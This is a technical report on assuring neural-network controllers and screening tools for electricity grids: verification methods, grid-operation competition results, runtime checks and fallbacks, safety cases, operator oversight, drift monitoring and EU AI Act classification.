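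The test system was a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, not a grid. At one level of measurement error, random errors over a million steps tilted the pole by at most 0.07°, while a sequence designed to excite the system's resonance tilted it by 0.44°. With one limit on the tilt, the method certified errors about five times as large as a standard method from control theory could. The method also works when the controller can choose only between fixed levels, which would suit grid equipment that is either on or off. But it proves only that the system stays within bounds, not that it settles at its target.

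The method needs a linear model of the equipment and a limit on the model's error. Engineers could plausibly provide both for a small voltage controller, but this would be much harder for a large grid after a severe fault, because generators behave very differently when the angles between them are large.

### Learned energy functions

Researchers can train a neural network to be the Lyapunov function instead of the controller. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (October 2025), Han, Xu and Zhang did this for grids recovering from large faults. Their Lyapunov function adds up the outputs of nine small networks, each for one type of bus, line or pair of buses. The same nine networks can be used for any grid made of these types of components, whatever its layout.

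Training again relies on counterexamples, which here are states where the energy would rise. The software's search method depends on the size of the grid.

| What Han and colleagues checked | How | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Energy function on small grids, initially 6 to 15 buses | A solver searches the whole range for violations | Proof, within a small tolerance |
| Energy function on medium grids, from 50 buses | Random samples | Empirical |
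| Energy function on 100 grids of at least 200 buses | 100 million random samples per grid | Empirical |
| Energy after faults on grids of 5, 14, 39 and 118 buses | 1,000 simulated cases per grid | Empirical |
| Separate stability conditions for microgrids of 4, 33 and 123 buses | Random samples | Empirical |

Han and colleagues argue that proofs on enough small grids, together with samples from medium ones, almost assure that the function is valid on medium grids too. This is reasonable because the neural networks are shared, but it is not proven. The function also assumes a simplified generator model and lines without losses. The grid stayed stable in all the simulated faults, so the tests show that the energy falls when it should but do not measure how well the function detects an approaching collapse.

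The microgrid results give good reason for caution about new layouts. Here the networks learn a condition for each bus, and the microgrid counts as stable if every bus meets its condition. Conditions trained on the 4-bus microgrid worked perfectly in tests on that grid. On the 123-bus microgrid, only 7% of the cases they classified as stable were stable.

Conditions trained on the 123-bus microgrid did much better, with no errors in the samples from any of the three grids. They remained valid in 40 of 42 variants with one bus removed. They recognise only about 16% of the stable cases on the 123-bus grid, though a condition that engineers derived by hand recognises 7%. Training took 412 rounds and stopped when a new set of 40,000 accepted cases contained no unstable one, so the conditions had several chances to pass by luck.

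### What the grid-operation competitions showed

Much of the research on controlling a whole grid comes from "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Software agents operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps. They can change generator output, but changing the grid's topology is cheapest. A substation can connect its lines, generators and loads to either of two metal bars, and moving a line between bars changes how power flows across the region. The task attracts researchers in reinforcement learning because it has an enormous number of possible combinations.

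The agents have to prevent overloads, because an overloaded line disconnects after a few steps. In the 2020 competition, a run ended as soon as any consumer lost supply. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports the results on two tracks, one with simulated attacks on lines and the other with changing shares of renewable power. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than one that never acts, and 80 if it kept the grid running for the whole week. The technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51.

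In nine of the 24 weeks with attacks, no agent lasted the full week. Almost all of these weeks were in winter, when demand was high. On the renewables track, the seven weeks that no agent completed all had renewable shares of 27% or 32%, while each week with a lower share was completed by at least one agent. The 32% cases were slightly outside the range in the training data. The agents therefore failed mostly in stressed or unfamiliar conditions.

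The ten best teams on each track all simulated candidate actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues wrote that the teams using reinforcement learning "did not totally trust RL only decisions". A program that used no learning, and only simulated actions from a list of 200, came second on the renewables track with a score of 49. Some of the teams' success also came from adapting to the competition itself, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) notes that agents are often partly tuned to a specific set-up.

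Agents have improved since then. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) reported an agent that survived 98.4% of the steps on a 14-bus grid, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. The agent uses tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions. A version of the search with no learned guidance still survived about 90% of the steps, so most of the gain over doing nothing came from simulation. In September, *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) reported that its best agent, a graph neural network, survived 96.7% of unseen episodes.

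These percentages are far from what a real grid needs. Each run in the study by Zetto and colleagues lasts 28 days. If failures come halfway through a run on average, surviving 98.4% of steps means about 3% of runs end in failure, or one failure every two and a half years. The simulated conditions are harsher than normal operation, so this is not a forecast of how often a real grid would fail, but an operator who tolerates one collapse in 1,000 years would need far stronger evidence.

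The newest result comes from a 2026 edition that the AI4RealNet project organised on a 118-bus grid. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) completed 189 of the 208 one-week scenarios in the final test without any learned decision rule. It uses approximate calculations to find promising actions, then simulates most of them before choosing one. The team had tried adding neural and other learned components to suggest, rank or directly choose actions. None brought a detectable benefit, and the component that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before.

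Part of the controller's success comes from a rule in the test environment. The simulated attacker cancels an attack if one of its possible targets in that region is already disconnected, so the controller, by design, keeps one such line per region out of service. In 764 local test runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and increased completed runs from 679 to 706. On a real grid, an attacker could choose a different line, and the disconnected lines would leave less spare capacity for surviving a failure. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain all this, but reinforcement learning can find such a loophole by itself, and the designers may not notice.

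### Clipping and projecting the output

Engineers can limit what a neural controller does even if nobody can prove that it is stable. The least demanding safeguard is clipping, which replaces any output beyond a limit with the limit itself and takes almost no computing time. Both studies by Cui and colleagues use clipping to keep commands within what the inverters can deliver.

Clipping limits the size of each action but does not make an unstable controller stable. Suppose the inverter in the voltage example has a gain of 5 and can change its reactive power by at most 10 megavars per step. Starting from a deviation of 4 points, the voltage goes through

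4, −1, 1.5, −2.25, 2.75, −2.25, 2.75, …

and keeps alternating between the last two values forever. Every action is within its limit and the voltage stays within 5% of nominal, so a monitor that checks only limits would raise no alarm. Meanwhile, the oscillation wears out equipment and disturbs neighbouring controllers.

Clipping set points one by one can also upset the balance between generation and demand. Suppose a network proposes 220, 180 and 100 megawatts for three generators to meet a demand of 500, but the first can produce only 200. Clipping leaves the grid 20 megawatts short. Projection instead finds the closest set points that satisfy all the limits together, by minimising

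Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²,

where p̂ᵢ is the network's proposal and pᵢ the corrected value. In this case, it gives 200, 190 and 110 megawatts.

Projection needs a model of the grid and an optimisation for every decision. This takes milliseconds with a few simple limits, but with the full alternating-current equations it can be almost as slow as the optimal power flow that the network was supposed to replace. The closest safe set points may also be more expensive than the best ones. Adding projection changes how the controller behaves, so a stability proof for the network alone may no longer apply.

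### Checking each action with a power-flow model

A power flow check can also cover the minutes after a controller's action. Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulate most actions over the next ten minutes. When a line is overloaded and the chosen action might not keep the grid running, they extend the simulation to 40 minutes. Their controller completed 706 of the 764 local runs with this longer check and 688 without it.

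The check also let the controller benefit from a conventional optimiser that was harmful when run alone. The optimiser proposes changes to generators, batteries and renewable output. On its own, with its published settings, it completed only 70 of the 764 runs, compared with 152 for doing nothing, mostly because it led to generator changes that were physically impossible. Including it as one source of proposals in the controller, where they were checked by simulation, raised the number of completed runs from 631 to 706.

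The main drawback is the time required. In the competition, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, which is fast enough for five-minute steps but far too slow for a relay. A fair comparison of speed should include the time taken by the check. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) does this by counting the full time per decision.

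How early the check catches an unstable controller depends on what it compares. Suppose the voltage controller has a gain of 4.2, slightly above the stability limit, and the check accepts any action that leaves the deviation below 5 points. It accepts the steps from 4 to −4.4 and from −4.4 to 4.84, and rejects only the next one, when the voltage is already close to its limit. A stricter rule, that each action must bring the voltage closer to nominal than doing nothing would, rejects the first step. This is the Lyapunov condition again, checked during operation instead of proved in advance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues apply a similar rule to many of their actions, accepting them only if they improve the predicted result.

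Any check can miss problems that its model leaves out. The simulations ignore unannounced outages, so an action can pass the check and still leave the grid unable to survive the next failure. To cover these outages, the check would have to repeat the simulation for each possible one. With 186 lines, that could increase the running time from 0.77 seconds to more than two minutes on one machine. A steady-state power flow check also cannot detect oscillations that develop within seconds.

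### Switching to a conventional controller

The strongest safeguard is to let a conventional controller take over when the neural network behaves badly. The switch has to happen while the conventional controller can still recover the situation. Suppose generators disconnect when the voltage is 10 points too high, and the voltage can rise by 1.5 points per step. If noticing the problem takes one step and stopping the rise takes two more, the switch must happen at

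10 − 3 × 1.5 = 5.5 points.

If the voltage can rise by 3 points per step, the switch to the conventional controller must happen at 1 point, and that controller will control the equipment most of the time.

Switching early from the neural network to a conventional controller gives up much of the network's benefit, often in the difficult conditions the operator wanted it for. The operator also has to maintain and test both controllers. Switching rapidly between them can cause instability even if each is stable alone, so the conventional controller should keep control for a minimum time after each switch to it. A person can also take over, but not within seconds.

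Disconnecting the equipment is a tempting fallback because it is simple, but it can make matters worse, as it did in the Iberian blackout.

### When the fallback uses the same bad data

Suppose the voltage sensor in the example freezes at 3 points above nominal. Even with a gain of 1, which is stable, the controller keeps absorbing more reactive power, and the true voltage falls by 1.5 points at every step. After six steps, it is 6 points below nominal while the sensor still reads 3 above. A conventional controller using the same sensor will do the same. Every action will pass a power flow check that starts from the frozen reading, and will also satisfy the stricter rule that each action must improve the voltage.

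Outdated topology can have the same effect. On the competition platform, a software problem left Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller using sensitivity factors from the grid's initial layout. These factors estimate how flows respond to an action. They helped to select candidate actions, but a separate alternating-current simulation then checked those candidates. If the simulation had also used the old layout, it could have approved actions that overloaded lines.

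The engineer therefore needs to trace where each safeguard's data come from. A second voltage sensor with its own communication link would expose the frozen reading. Comparing the voltage before and after each action is cheaper, since a reading that doesn't move after a large change in reactive power is probably wrong. If no trustworthy measurement remains, the controller can hold its last safe output. This avoids making the problem worse, but leaves the voltage uncontrolled until the data return.

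## Approving, trialling and supervising a network in the control room

Tests, certificates and proofs each cover only part of what an approver needs to know. A safety case uses them as evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A team at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

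AMLAS has six stages. The engineer works out what the wider system requires of the component, turns this into requirements that a model can meet or fail, gathers the data, and then trains, verifies and deploys the model. The engineer writes part of the argument at each stage, and after a failure may have to return to any earlier one.

The method mainly suits networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, so it fits a security classifier better than a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It also covers only the component. The tolerable level of risk has to be set elsewhere, and the argument explicitly assumes that the resulting requirement is correct.

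### A safety case for a network that flags insecure states

Suppose an operator simulates the grid's response to several hundred possible failures every 15 minutes. A neural network repeats the assessment every minute, using the latest state estimate. For each failure it predicts a stability index, and it flags the grid as insecure if any index is too low. Staff decide what to do about the flag. (The figures for this grid are invented.)

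The earlier target of one unnoticed insecure state in 50 years applies here too. If the conventional simulation catches nine of every ten insecure states that the network misses, the network can miss one every five years and still meet the target. If the grid becomes insecure 40 times a year, that is one in every 200 insecure states.

False alarms need a limit too, because staff stop responding to a flag that is usually wrong. If the grid has 40 insecure episodes a year and each lasts half an hour, it is insecure for 1,200 of the year's 525,600 minutes. False alarms in 1% of the remaining minutes would come to about 14 a day, and fewer than one flag in five would be right. With a limit of two false alarms a day, about three flags in five would be right.

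The claim is then:

On this grid, within the stated input range, the network misses at most one insecure episode in 200 and raises at most two false alarms a day.

The input range covers demand from 18,000 to 52,000 megawatts, errors of up to 1% in voltages and 3% in line flows, and 400 listed combinations of lines out of service. The state estimate must be less than two minutes old. If the inputs fall outside these limits, the screen must show "not assessed" instead of the last label.

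| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| One miss in 200 is strict enough | Calculation from the tolerable frequency | The simulation catches fewer than nine misses in ten |
| The data represent the input range | Counts of cases by season, weather and grid layout | Conditions that nobody thought to simulate |
| The network meets the limit on misses | No misses in 2,297 simulated insecure episodes kept out of training | Real episodes that are harder than simulated ones |
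| Input errors don't hide an insecure state | Proofs around measured states, and sampling where a proof doesn't finish | Errors larger than the stated range |
| The installed system works like the tested one | Tests with the control room's own software, including frozen and missing data | Delays or faults that the tests leave out |
| Staff respond to flags in time | Exercises in a training simulator | Staff are more alert in an exercise than on a quiet night |
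| The evidence stays valid | Monitoring and re-approval | Slow changes to the grid |

The figure of 2,297 episodes is the direct bound from the earlier sampling tests for a limit of one in 200. The episodes have to be independent and typical of those on the real grid, so Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that a simulator represents real operation. Collecting 2,297 episodes from the real grid would take 57 years.

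### The weakest link

The weakest part of this case is the state estimate, which lies outside the network. The network and the conventional simulation both start from it, so a fault in the estimate can disable both.

State estimators in transmission control rooms solve about 99.9% of cases, usually within 60 seconds (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*). If the unsolved cases were spread evenly, one would coincide with an insecure episode about once in 25 years. If the screen kept showing the last "secure" label, these cases would exceed the limit of one unnoticed insecure state in 50 years even if the neural network were perfect. Unsolved cases are probably more common when the grid is under stress, as they were in August 2003.

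Showing "not assessed" whenever there is no fresh estimate easily fixes this problem. It doesn't help when the estimator reaches a plausible but wrong solution, for example because a line's status is recorded incorrectly. The operator would need to find out how often that happens, perhaps by comparing the estimates with separate phasor measurements. This would improve safety more than reducing the network's misses from one in 200 to one in 2,000.

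The grid model behind the simulation is nearly as serious a concern, because a network that perfectly learns a flawed model's labels will pass every test.

### From replay to limited automatic action

A good safety case justifies a trial, which tests the assumptions in the case. Stewart and colleagues recommend starting in "shadow mode", in which the neural network runs alongside normal operation without affecting it. Staff must then approve each recommendation, and automation follows only for specific functions. Replaying past data exposes obvious faults with even less effort than shadow mode, so it should come first.

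| Step | What the network can affect | Needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Nothing | Correct flags in past emergencies, and "not assessed" where the data had failed | Any miss that engineers can't explain |
| Parallel running for a year | Nothing, because staff can't see the output | At most two false alarms a day, and output on time in storms | Two missed episodes, or inputs often outside the range |
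| Advice | Staff decisions | Staff respond in time and catch deliberate errors in exercises | Staff ignore flags or follow them without checking |
| Limited automatic action | Small, reversible changes | A new safety case, an independent check and a tested off-switch | Any harmful action, or a failure of the check |

The replay has to use the data as they first arrived, with the gaps and delays, because operators often clean their archives afterwards. It should include the worst days on record, and none of those days may be in the training data. There will only be a handful, so engineers should examine each one in detail instead of calculating a percentage. For example, replaying the afternoon of 14 August 2003 would test whether the screen showed "not assessed" once the estimator had failed.

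Stewart and colleagues suggest, as an example of a success criterion, that the recommendations be correct 99% of the time. That would be a poor criterion for this network because the grid is secure in 99.8% of minutes, so a program that always showed "secure" would meet it.

Parallel running can't establish the miss rate either. In a year with 40 insecure episodes and no misses, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the network misses fewer than about one in 14. A year of parallel running can show how often false alarms occur and whether real inputs resemble the simulated ones, and it can expose a very bad network. A network with a true miss rate of one in 200 would miss two or more episodes in only about 2% of such years, so two misses are a good reason to stop the trial. It would miss exactly one in about one year in six, and a single miss is a reason to investigate.

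Once staff act on the network's advice, it is harder to tell whether the advice was right. If the network flags a state as insecure, an operator moves generation, and nothing goes wrong, the flag may have been right or the grid may have been secure all along. To find out which, engineers have to save the state from before the action and simulate it. The share of flags that staff accept does not measure accuracy, because staff may have got used to agreeing.

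A sensible first automatic action would be to start the full simulation early whenever the network raises a flag. A false alarm would then use only some computing time. A later step might let the software shift up to 50 megawatts between two generators after the simulation has confirmed the flag. Because the network would then help to move equipment, the engineer has to reconsider whether the function needs an integrity level. The false-alarm limit also has to become much stricter, since two false alarms a day are tolerable as messages but would probably be unacceptable as 730 unnecessary generator movements a year.

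### Whether an operator would catch the mistake

NERC holds that the human operator should have the final say. This keeps responsibility clear, and an experienced operator may know things missing from the data, such as that a crew is about to start work on a line. But it improves safety only if the operator has enough time and information to disagree.

Stewart and colleagues pass on a warning from NERC's human-factors advice that people often assume an AI system reasons as they do. They recommend showing staff the main factors behind each recommendation and how uncertain it is. For the flagging network, the most useful explanation would be one that staff can check, unlike a bare confidence score of 97%. For example, a conventional power flow calculation can confirm or refute within seconds that "losing line A would overload line B by 12%".

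There is little direct evidence about how grid operators behave with such tools, but good reason to expect over-reliance. A network that meets its target misses one insecure state in five years. With five crews sharing the shifts, each crew would be on duty for a miss about once in 25 years, so almost everything an operator experiences will suggest that the network is always right.

Over-reliance can also invalidate the calculation behind the target. If staff come to trust the network so much that they often overlook the slower simulation, the simulation might in practice catch only five in ten of the network's misses instead of nine. Unnoticed insecure states would then occur once in ten years instead of once in 50, although neither program had changed. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the requirements to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily,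 whenever a person serves as the backup.

Operators' skills also decline. CIGRÉ warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven results affect operations. Stewart and colleagues want staff to keep practising core grid operation alongside the new tools. In simulator exercises, the network could raise wrong flags and miss emergencies at unannounced times. The exercises could also include shifts without the network, because an operator who has never worked without it is poorly prepared to take over when it fails.

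Decisions can also become misaligned when some operators have AI assistance and others don't, according to a RAND study cited by Stewart and colleagues. For example, one control room might get an early flag and reduce the flow on a shared line while its neighbour, without the flag, increases it. A trial therefore has to include neighbouring operators, at least by telling them what the neural network can recommend.

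### When alarms arrive every second

Choi and colleagues estimate that a transmission operator in Texas could receive more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of February 2021, compared with about 1,000 normally. They based the figures on the number of components in the grid, not on a count of actual alarms. The rate rises from about one alarm every minute and a half to more than one a second. Nobody can review alarms that quickly, so a flag that appears as one more line in the list will probably go unread.

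The flag therefore needs its own place on the screen, and repeated flags for the same problem should appear as one. Choi and colleagues propose using generative AI to link alarms to useful actions, and note that utilities have been asking suppliers to fix alarm floods for more than a decade, without much progress. A filter would be very valuable in a storm, but it could hide a critical alarm. The engineer would have to set a limit on hidden critical alarms, as for missed insecure states, and staff should be able to see the full list of alarms.

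### The time a person needs

Choi and colleagues divide an operator's decision into eight steps. The operator collects the data, puts them in context, judges whether the situation is normal, and considers what will happen if it continues. The operator then finds the right procedure, weighs the options with colleagues, issues an instruction, and checks the result.

If each of the first seven steps takes 20 seconds, the instruction goes out after 140 seconds. The state estimate can add up to 60 seconds, and a power station may take perhaps five minutes to respond, so more than eight minutes can pass before the grid changes. The network's running time of a few milliseconds adds almost nothing to this delay.

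| Situation | Time available | Can a person review the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A relay disconnects a short circuit | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds | No |
| Frequency falls to the load-shedding level, in the earlier example | Under 5 seconds | No |
| Iberian blackout, from the first loss of generation to separation from France | 24 seconds | No |
| August 2003, from the loss of N-1 security until only load shedding might have helped | 41 minutes | Yes, with a working warning |
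| A demand forecast for the next day | Hours | Yes |

The whole Iberian collapse could have happened between two state estimates. ERCOT expects machine learning to help operators decide faster "during critical moments". That is plausible when operators have minutes, but when they have only seconds, asking for their approval either delays the action until it is useless or leads them to approve it without thinking.

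Review can also fail because there are too many decisions. A set-point calculator that runs every five minutes makes about 105,000 proposals a year. Checking them all, at 140 seconds each, would take nearly half of one person's time on every shift. Almost every proposal would be fine, so after a few weeks most people would approve them without looking.

Where a person can't review each action, people can still decide in advance which actions the software may take, how large they may be and when it must stop. An automatic check or fallback then has to provide protection during operation, and the safety case shouldn't assume that the operator will catch individual errors.

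### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

After approval, the software must keep checking that the neural network is working within its stated input range. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight. The car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. On a grid, the equivalent check covers demand, the lines in service, the age of the data and many combinations of readings.

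Combinations are the hardest part. Suppose the flows on two lines normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.95. Let a and b be their distances from average, in standard deviations. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance d, is given by

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

If both flows are 2 standard deviations above average, d is about 2.0, which is ordinary. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, d is about 12.6, though each reading on its own looks equally normal in both cases. One possible cause is a line that is out of service but still recorded as connected, so this check offers some protection at the weakest part of the safety case.

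When the distance is too large, the screen should show "not assessed" and the full simulation should start. The check measures how familiar an input is, so it can't establish whether the network is right or wrong. During the replay, the approver also has to find out how often the check would have switched the network off. If it did so in every major storm, the network would be safe but of little help when staff most needed it.

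The software itself needs to be monitored separately. Stewart and colleagues describe a "watchdog" program that some utilities use to track input data quality and processing time. FirstEnergy's control room had nothing like this in 2003.

### Noticing drift

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the grid changes. For example, new data centres change the pattern of demand, and solar farms replace generators that have heavy rotating parts. Waiting for missed insecure states would reveal drift far too slowly, because even if the miss rate doubled to one in 100, misses would still be two and a half years apart on average.

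The stability index gives much earlier warning, because every full simulation produces a value to compare with the network's prediction. That makes 96 comparisons a day. If the network's typical error is 3 points and the errors are independent, their daily average will typically vary by only

3 / √96 ≈ 0.3 points,

so a shift of one point would be obvious within a day. Errors 15 minutes apart are usually related, and a week or two is more realistic. Engineers should track the error separately for states close to the security limit, since an average over all states could hide a problem there.

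Hawkins and colleagues also require a log of the errors that engineers expect from the model, with a planned response to each. Control room staff could add every wrong or puzzling flag to such a log. Stewart and colleagues suggest a committee within the utility to review incidents like these. The committee should have the power to withdraw the network and should include some members who did not help build it.

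### What cancels an approval

An approval covers one version of the network, on one grid, with particular safeguards. A change to any of these can invalidate part of the evidence supporting it.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, however small | Proofs and test results for the old network | All tests of the network, then parallel running |
| A new line or power station | Training data, simulated labels and proofs for the affected layouts | Simulations, tests, and probably training |
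| A new limit on a line or voltage | Labels near the old limit | Labelling and testing |
| New instruments or estimation software | The stated range of input errors | Error measurements and robustness tests |
| Different computer hardware | Timing, and proofs with a very small margin | Installation tests and a check of rounding |
| Retirement of the conventional simulation | The limit of one miss in 200 | The whole calculation, starting from the hazard |

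Without the conventional simulation, the network could miss only one insecure state in 50 years, or one in 2,000, so relaxing safeguards is risky. Stewart and colleagues think a utility can relax rule-based checks on an AI system as trust increases, although they think it is good to keep the checks as a safety net. Years without an incident may only show that the checks worked. The operator should remove a check only if the safety case still meets its target without it.

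Stewart and colleagues recommend retraining or revalidating the network perhaps every year, and after major changes to the system. Routine maintenance can't trigger a full re-approval, because lines go out of service every day. The original input range therefore has to include the usual outages. If a combination of outages isn't listed, the screen shows "not assessed" until engineers have tested it.

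They also recommend automatic retraining as new data arrive, with "proper validation gates". The software may prepare a new version automatically, but a person should approve its release. The new version goes back to replay and then runs in parallel while the old one stays in service. This parallel period can be shorter than the first one if the changes are small. Engineers should look closely at cases where the two versions disagree, because a new version can correct 30 mistakes and introduce five new ones, one of which might be dangerous. They should also keep the old version ready in case they need to restore it.

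Each re-approval needs fresh test cases. Once engineers have added a missed episode to the training data, a correct answer on that episode is no longer much evidence of reliability. Reusing the same 2,297 test cases for successive versions also makes it more likely that a bad version will eventually pass by luck.

Operators' reactions to the network's flags make poor training labels. If operators dismiss a correct flag during a busy night and the software records it as a false alarm, retraining will teach the network to miss similar states. Stewart and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the ways a model can become skewed. Simulating the saved grid state gives better labels.

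A utility can't supervise a network it doesn't know it has, and it may not know about one inside a purchased product. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The regulator's concerns include "functional brittleness", and it will compare the utilities' policies with common governance frameworks. Utilities will also have to report twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The inquiry has not yet reported findings, so it provides no evidence of how well utilities supervise these systems. For networks in control rooms, the lists would be much more useful if they recorded which version is running, what conditions it was approved for and when someone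 last tested it.

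## What laws, grid rules and official guidance require

Little of the testing and supervision described so far is compulsory. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some neural networks on the grid to be robust, but it does not specify how robust. In North America, binding standards cover the data and assessments that operators rely on, whatever software produces them. Neither set of rules includes a robustness test for neural networks.

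### How grid software becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act defines an AI system broadly, as software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the Commission's guidance on this definition gives the example of software that estimates energy consumption from smart-meter data. A household forecaster like the one by Kong and colleagues is therefore an AI system. This classification alone brings few duties, because most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems.

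An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs outside safety approval under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. Protection relays are not among those products. The relevant list for the grid is Annex III, which sets out sensitive uses, including AI meant to serve as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply.

The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, narrows that definition. Under recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify.

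Suppose a company sells a neural network that calculates generator set points to save fuel. The network has no safety function because its stated purpose is optimisation, even though bad set points could overload a line. It is less clear whether the network could still qualify because of the harm its failure would cause, since the recital doesn't mention that test.

The provider, who develops the system and sells it or puts it into use, has most of the duties. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A grid operator that builds a neural network for its own control room is both provider and deployer. An operator can also become the provider of a purchased product by changing the product's purpose, for example by connecting advisory software to circuit breakers.

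### What Article 15 requires

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. People must be able to oversee the system, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign trained staff to this oversight and monitor how the system performs.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

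For robustness, the system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. These would include noisy measurements, missing readings and a wrong line status. The provider may achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. The requirement applies to the whole system, so a fragile set-point network followed by a reliable power flow check could comply.

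The cybersecurity part lists adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) and the poisoning of training data. A provider therefore needs different evidence for robustness and for cybersecurity. For example, Song and colleagues' voltage stability classifier might meet the robustness requirement because it withstood random errors, but it would need substantial protection against attackers to meet the cybersecurity requirement.

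Article 15 doesn't specify a range of input error, a maximum failure probability or whether guarantees should be worst-case or probabilistic. One provider could decide that missing one insecure state in 20 is appropriate, and another could choose one in 2,000. A target derived from the hazard, as in the earlier examples, would be much easier to defend to a regulator than one chosen to match the test results.

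### Who checks, and against which standards

For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside body has to examine the neural network before it goes into service. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, and a national market surveillance authority can investigate later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act What Energy Executives Should Know Before August 2026*. An operator that builds its own neural network would be its developer, user and assessor, so the only independent check before it goes into service would come from members of the approval committee who did not help build it.

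Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into requirements an engineer can test. A system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI. The others are still in development.

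ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, which include verification. Engineers can use it now, but it sets no pass thresholds, and meeting the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The EU gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk AI. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

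According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It is unclear whether annual retraining counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, an operator that installs a voltage controller in November 2027 could retrain it every year without ever having to meet Article 15. If it does, operators would have a reason to avoid retraining an outdated neural network, which could be worse for safety.

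### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Florence School of Regulation expects the final version by the end of 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it as of early December.

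Under the draft, a system in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, its use concerns the running of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity".

The Commission interprets "safety component" narrowly here. According to McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm or property damage. It can do this by detecting dangerous situations or urgent maintenance needs, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another system that does one of these things. This interpretation excludes software that only informs people or optimises performance.

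A critical entity is an organisation that an EU member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), it must provide an essential service, operate and have infrastructure in that state, and be important enough that an incident would cause significant disruption. A national transmission operator should qualify easily. A small local utility may not, so the same voltage controller could be high-risk at one company but not at another.

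Designation has also been slow. Most governments had not yet implemented the directive in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. The compliance-software company Modulos wrote in *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (May 2026) that many utilities still had no designation.

Suppliers may not know which customers are critical entities, because operators don't have to tell them. An operator can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing contract. This may work well, since a buyer can ask for a specific failure rate, while the law requires only an appropriate level.

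Modulos argues, plausibly, that the designation requirement goes beyond the Act. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the 2022 directive. That definition covers assets and systems necessary for an essential service, and whether a government has designated their owner is a separate question. A court could therefore decide that a small utility's controller is high-risk after all.

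The Commission also gives examples for electricity in its online guide, *Critical Infrastructure*.

| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control around a site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability | Yes | No separate reason given |
| Demand forecasting to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
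| Predictions of energy use, given as recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, for example over 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
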